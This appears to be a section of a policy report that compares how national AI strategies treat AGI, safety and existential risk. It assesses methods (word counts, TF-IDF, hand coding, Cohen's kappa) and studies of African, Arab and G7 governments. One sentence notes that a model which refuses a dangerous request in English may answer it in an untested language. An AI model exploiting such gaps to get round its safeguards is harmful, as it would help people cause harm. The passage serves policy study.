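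Official language is an unreliable guide to ambition. Qian describes two Chinese organisations that worked on AI that improves AI but did not use the usual term for it. A regulator who watched only the laboratories that talk about AGI would overlook both. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system, which feeds its agents' experience back into training, designed more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

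Whether a government's risk rules apply to work it funds therefore matters more than whether its strategy mentions AGI. South Korea's duty would apply to any developer that passed the threshold, including one with a government grant. In AI Plus, China's State Council promised AI companies more public funding and government purchases, but did not make either conditional on tests for loss of control.

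## What comparisons of many strategies have found

Governments have published dozens of national AI strategies, which researchers compare by either counting words or sorting passages into categories. Both methods can miss what a government has written about very capable AI. Most comparative studies address other questions, such as which countries invest in data or skills, and only a few have looked for AGI or existential risk.

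### Counting words and coding passages

To count words, a researcher picks terms such as "risk" or "safety" and uses a computer to count how often each occurs, usually as a share of all the words in a document. This takes little work, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same number. But the count doesn't measure meaning, which causes three kinds of error.

Keyword searches can mislead because a word may have more than one sense. Azin and Zandhessami report a common "misalignment" between ethical objectives for AI and the rules meant to achieve them, which is unrelated to what a model has learned to pursue. Since the US renaming order of September 2026, a count of "Super Intelligence" in federal papers would be misleading for the same reason. Governments may also discuss a subject in different words. The US AI Action Plan has a programme on interpretability and AI control but does not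 use "alignment" in its technical sense, so a search for that term would miss the programme. Finally, a search for "AGI" would miss a definition that excludes AGI without naming it, as Germany's did in 2018.

Coding by hand avoids most of these errors. A person reads each passage and gives it a category or rating under written rules, as with the five levels of treatment. Two careful readers may still disagree, so good studies have a second person code the same texts independently and report how often the two coders agree.

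Even that figure can mislead when the subject is rare. Suppose two readers each mark five of 100 passages as about loss of control, but never mark the same one. Their agreement is 90 percent because neither marked the other 90 passages, although they haven't agreed on a single example. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and would be slightly below zero here.

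Researchers now use language models for some of this coding. For its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative used one to classify about 1,000 documents, most of them American, by the risks they cover. The initiative warns that the model tended to overstate coverage when documents contained general language about governance. A study that relied on such a model could wrongly find concern about advanced AI in a strategy that only promised "responsible innovation".

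### One phrase put through both methods

Britain's 2021 strategy referred to "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The table shows what an exact-word search would find in that phrase.

| Search term | Matches |
|---|---|
| risk | 1 |
| safety | 0 |
| AGI | 0 |
| alignment | 0 |
| aligned | 1 |
| Artificial General Intelligence | 1 |

A search for "safety", "AGI" and "alignment" would miss the phrase. A search for "risk" alone would find it but could not separate it from a warning about the risk of falling behind other countries. Even with the right term, the score would be tiny, because a single use in a 20,000-word strategy is 0.005 percent of the text.

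Someone coding the strategy by hand would recognise at once that the phrase is about AI with the wrong goals, but would find it harder to decide how much weight to give it. Asked how prominent safety is in the strategy, one reader could reasonably answer "low" because the passages on AGI fill only a few lines of a ten-year plan. Another could reasonably answer "medium" because the government also gave officials three tasks on advanced AI. On the five levels, the phrase alone counts as a stated position, and the strategy reaches "task assigned" only if the reader connects the phrase with actions listed elsewhere.

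### Why a study of 11 countries found no AGI

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), from the Athens University of Economics and Business, offers the most direct comparative finding on AGI. It examined official documents from 11 countries, the EU and several other international bodies, and reported that none of the countries' documents addressed AGI.

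This result depends heavily on the choice of documents. For Britain, the comparison included the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a bill introduced in the House of Lords, but not the 2021 strategy, which discusses AGI. For the United States, it included two memoranda of April 2025 on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. It left out the 2016 policy report, which estimated when general AI might arrive, and the 2023 research plan, which warned of existential risk from developing such AI. The finding may be correct for the sample, but it doesn't show that these governments had never addressed AGI.

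Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers either consider existing laws adequate for AGI or think special laws will be necessary only once it exists. A simpler explanation for some of the documents is that officials who write instructions for buying software have little reason to mention AGI.

The study also counted ten terms, including "risk", "safe", "ethic" and "liability", but not AGI or fairness. Britain ranked second of the ten countries for "risk", with about 7.4 uses per 1,000 words to Australia's 8.9. Yet the law firm Hogan Lovells had read the Action Plan as a move away from "safety and risk" towards growth. The count can't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't record what the risks were.

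Another problem is that China's figures appear to come from a very short text. They are all either zero or multiples of about 0.046 percent, which suggests a text of roughly 2,200 words in which "risk" occurs once and "liability" three times. One more use of "risk" could have doubled China's score for that word. The study found little emphasis on liability at the national level. Israel's documents had the highest share, at about 1.5 uses per 1,000 words. Word frequency shows that a government raised the subject, but not whether a patient's family would find it any easier to win a claim.

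Koundouri and colleagues also compared 1,639 academic papers on AI law with 1,015 on AGI, and they are encouraged that the number on AI law has been growing faster. This is a weak reason for hope, because legislatures can ignore papers and much of the work on AI law may concern systems already in use.

### Existential risk in 40 countries

A team in Beijing led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked a broader question. Its *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), published in February of that year, scored 40 countries on six areas:

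- the safety problems they face, including cyberattacks and AI incidents;
- institutions such as AI safety institutes;
- laws and technical frameworks;
- research on AI safety;
- participation in international agreements and meetings;
- planning for existential risk.

The United States came first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Peru was last with 15.8. But the index lists every government's planning against existential risk as "Currently None".

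Governments account for 60 percent of the score in that area and companies for 40 percent. The company scores come from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave six developers for their existential safety strategies. Four of the developers were American, one was British and one was Chinese. The best grade was Anthropic's D+, and three companies failed. The other 37 countries had no graded developer, so the differences between countries' scores in this area came from a few company grades, not from anything their governments had done.

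"None" is also harsh on Britain. By February 2025 its government had assigned officials to monitor existential risks and was paying an institute to test models for loss of control. The index counted that institute under a different heading, and a task for officials is not a strategy. There may well have been no government with a published plan devoted to existential risk from AI, but the stated criterion is only a government's "strategic approach" to such risks. A measure that gives Britain and Peru the same zero is too coarse to track progress, and the five levels would separate them.

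The index also found that nine countries and the EU had set up or designated specialised AI safety institutions. Seventeen of the 40 countries had laws or frameworks related to AI safety, although most of the laws were about cybersecurity and information security. China and the United States each produced about 28 percent of the research papers on AI safety, a field in which alignment was among the main topics. However, neither country's government had a plan for the worst case, according to the index.

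Five months later, the same team published a wider ranking of AI governance, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It found that all 40 countries had published national AI strategies, but by the team's assessment none had planned for existential risk. China took first place from the United States, mainly because Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110. Chinese public bodies paid for the work, which is a reason to check a ranking that puts China first, but the revocation was a real change, and the team explained how it affected the score.

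### Groups of countries, and what they leave out

Other studies have sorted countries into groups with similar strategies. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six attributes. For example, in algorithmic management, a typical "high" strategy contained all four components the researchers looked for, a "medium" one covered only bias and transparency, and a "low" one had none. The study placed each country in the group it most resembled. If the components count equally, a strategy with bias, transparency and one more component is halfway between high and medium, so a small difference in how someone interprets the strategy could decide its label.

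The United States scored high on all six attributes. Canada scored low on all six, but its strategy was almost entirely about research and talent, so a low score could simply mean that a strategy covered few topics.

In 2023, J.P. Singh, Amarda Shehu and their doctoral students at George Mason University used topic modelling, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur together, on 213 documents from 54 countries. They didn't have to choose the words in advance, so the method could reveal themes that nobody had thought to look for. But it needs a good deal of text to form a topic, so it would miss a sentence or two about AGI among hundreds of pages on schools and data.

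The Stimson Center summary lists transport, education, data ethics and regulation among the strategies' main topics. The United States and China covered basic research in the most depth, and the EU did the same for data governance and ethics. The researchers also found a group of strategies influenced by Britain and a Latin American group in which Spain was prominent. They described national plans as often "performative", written partly for an international audience, and thought that documents from individual ministries better showed how far a policy had developed.

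The largest recent comparison of this kind is *How countries write their AI futures*, which Antoine and Chalmers published in LSE Business Review in 2026. They scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and found four groups. Their software compared texts by content rather than exact words, so two strategies could score alike even if they used different words.

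| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced, with more on ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth-oriented, with more on climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with more on the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Little on any of the eight themes | Finland, United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

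Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the usual division into American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what strategies emphasise. The table supports this conclusion, since EU members appear in all four groups and India and Japan are in the same group as China.

These groups are not a reliable guide to how governments treat advanced AI, because none of the eight themes is the safety of advanced systems. For example, South Korea and New Zealand are in the same group, but only South Korea has plans for AGI research and legal duties for developers of very large systems.

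A country's position can also depend on which document a study uses. Antoine and Chalmers placed the United States using the 2025 AI Action Plan, and note that the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would have put the country elsewhere on their map. The choice would also affect a study of alignment, because only the Action Plan calls for research on interpretability and control.

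### African strategies

Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. Few of these countries build frontier models, so their strategies help show whether concern about advanced AI extends beyond the countries that develop it.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied Africa in two parts. They read strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the Union between 2023 and 2026. They considered letting a computer find the topics but decided that the collection was too small and varied. Instead they read every document in full and coded the strategies on four dimensions:

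1. Tone: enthusiastic about AI, cautious, or "instrumental", which means treating AI as a tool that needs managing.
2. Emphasis on development: how far the document presents AI as a driver of the economy and better public services.
3. Safety and risk: how prominent these subjects are, and which kind of risk the document discusses.
4. Depth: whether it provides for implementation, monitoring and enforcement or only states aspirations.

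The third dimension separates "proximate" risks from "structural" ones. Proximate risks come from AI already in use and include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Structural risks are slower or larger. They include loss of control over advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, but also the concentration of power in a few companies or states and the loss of democratic accountability.

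All 13 countries' strategies put high emphasis on development, and all but Mauritania's were substantive in depth. The ratings for safety varied much more.

| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya, African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
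| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not studied |
| Uganda | Not studied | Low |

Of the ten governments whose strategies and public statements were both rated, four gave safety less prominence in their statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Leaders often speak about AI to investors or voters, who want to hear about jobs, while a strategy has room for a chapter on risk. Iluobe and Selvan warn that a government may promise more in that chapter than it can deliver.

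Where governments did discuss safety, they wrote mostly about proximate risks, above all disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Morocco went furthest in addressing the risks of advanced AI. No government wrote much about structural risks, and neither did the African Union in its continental strategy.

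The ratings are less reliable than the table suggests. The 35 statements come from 11 governments, about three each, and some governments' statements were missing because of language problems. The study doesn't report that a second person checked the coding. Its main distinction, between proximate and structural risk, is also hard to apply. Kenya's strategy names "platform power" and "data colonialism" as challenges. These look like structural risks under the study's own definition, since they concern dependence on a few foreign companies, but the study discusses them as examples of attention to proximate risk. The finding that African governments say little about AI escaping human control is probably sound, but the broader claim that they neglect structural risk may partly depend on how the study classified risks like these.

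### Whether safety is a luxury

One explanation is that governments can afford to work on safety only after they have met more basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu as saying that it is odd to discuss AI where people lack electricity. A health ministry short of nurses has good reason to ignore a danger that it didn't create and that may never arise.

They accept part of this but argue that the most important risks for Africa are immediate. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI reported attempts to use AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. They also argue that the conflict between safety and opportunity is not fixed, because optimistic rhetoric makes regulation look like an obstacle and large technology companies influence which problems governments take up.

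The first reply is correct about disinformation but doesn't help much with structural risk. African governments already pay some attention to the harms in these examples. Someone who thinks loss of control is a luxury concern can agree that election fraud is urgent and still want to leave frontier models to the US and Chinese governments.

Iluobe and Selvan argue more convincingly for early attention to structural risk when they discuss lock-in. A government that builds its public services on one foreign company's model, under standards written elsewhere, will find it expensive to change either later. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and research they cite found that safety tests designed elsewhere don't work reliably in African conditions. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its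 testers never tried.

It is an overstatement to call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". A ministry with five AI specialists can't send them to every international meeting and also run a programme for farmers. But some precautions need very few resources. A government that buys AI for its hospitals could require the supplier to report serious faults and let the hospitals switch to another model. These terms would help with ordinary errors now and reduce dependence on one developer.

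The pattern also has political reasons. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims, fit into existing regulation and often affect politicians directly. Loss of control has had few identifiable victims, and no African parliament can prevent it alone. Iluobe and Selvan recognise this difficulty but argue that it makes taking part in international negotiations more valuable, because the rules will apply to African users whether or not their governments helped to write them.

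### Arab strategies

*National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), a study from the Arab Monetary Fund, used a more elaborate form of word counting. It compares the language of each government's strategy with the country's score on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. The study covers 11 countries: the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman), Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Algeria and Morocco.

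A simple count favours words that every strategy uses, so Bendob weighted each term by how distinctive it was, using a method called TF-IDF. In its basic form, the score is the number of times a term occurs in a document, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the term. With 11 strategies, a term that one government uses ten times scores about 24 if only that strategy contains it, about 8 if five do, and zero if all 11 do. Most software adjusts the formula slightly so that common terms keep some weight. The method is good at finding what makes a strategy unusual but can hide agreement. If all 11 governments insisted on "human control" of AI, for example, the basic formula would give the phrase no weight.

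The terms came from a fixed list based on the four parts of the IMF index: digital infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. Infrastructure terms scored highest, with phrases such as "digital transformation" near the top. Terms for regulation and ethics had moderate scores, and those for skills were lower. The choice of documents partly explains this result, because those for Algeria, Lebanon and Morocco were general digital strategies that included AI. The study examined economic preparedness, so it provides little evidence either way about how the strategies treat AGI.

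Bendob also reports a paradox that less prepared countries have more ambitious strategies, while better prepared ones have become complacent. But Bendob measures ambition by how strongly a text emphasises terms from the list, so a government could raise its score by repeating those terms. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt wrote their strategies before the IMF published its index in 2023, so some of their apparent complacency may only reflect that timing.

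The study's warning about enforcement is more convincing. Many Arab strategies mention ethical principles, but few create a regulator or a law to apply them. Without these, a strategy that promises fairness gives a rejected loan applicant nobody to complain to. The average score for regulation and ethics on the IMF index was 0.115, well below Europe's 0.17, with large differences between countries. Bendob calls this the region's weakest area, although digital infrastructure averaged slightly less, at 0.111.

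Morocco and Egypt appear in both the Arab and the African studies. Iluobe and Selvan found Morocco unusually attentive to safety, while Bendob put it in a group of nine countries that share an interest in digital systems and open data. The two studies asked different questions and may have used different Moroccan documents.

### Whether attention to safety rose and then fell

Most of these comparisons describe strategies at one moment. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) follows one group of governments over time, which makes it easier to find a trend. The group is the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan).

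G7 governments were mostly enthusiastic when they took up AI in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 their leaders also promised to encourage industry to deal with safety, liability, bias and possible misuse. The group paid much more attention to risk in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code called for investment in safety research and for tests of whether models could copy themselves. Documents from 2024 discussed both benefits and risks at length. In June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". The main concerns it raised were the strain on electricity grids and the danger of being left out of the technological revolution.

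A missing word is weak evidence, and a code for developers will naturally contain more about safety than a statement about prosperity. Comparing the leaders' statements of 2018 and 2025 is fairer, and also shows a decline. Kraus found similar changes elsewhere. The Paris summit of February 2025 concentrated on investment, and NATO's plan for adopting new technology allowed some procedural risk so that adoption could be faster. Exceptions included continued joint testing by several safety institutes and new laws in American states.

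Kraus shows that Trump's return to office, though an obvious cause, can't be the only one. In 2022, France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. The French start-up Mistral then raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models by late 2023, the same year that the G7 wrote its code on advanced AI.

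The G7's language supports the idea that attention to safety rose and then fell, at least up to the summer of 2025. But laws that legislatures had passed during the earlier period of concern took effect after many leaders had turned to other topics. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, two months after the G7 statement that left out "safety", and South Korea's law took effect in January 2026.
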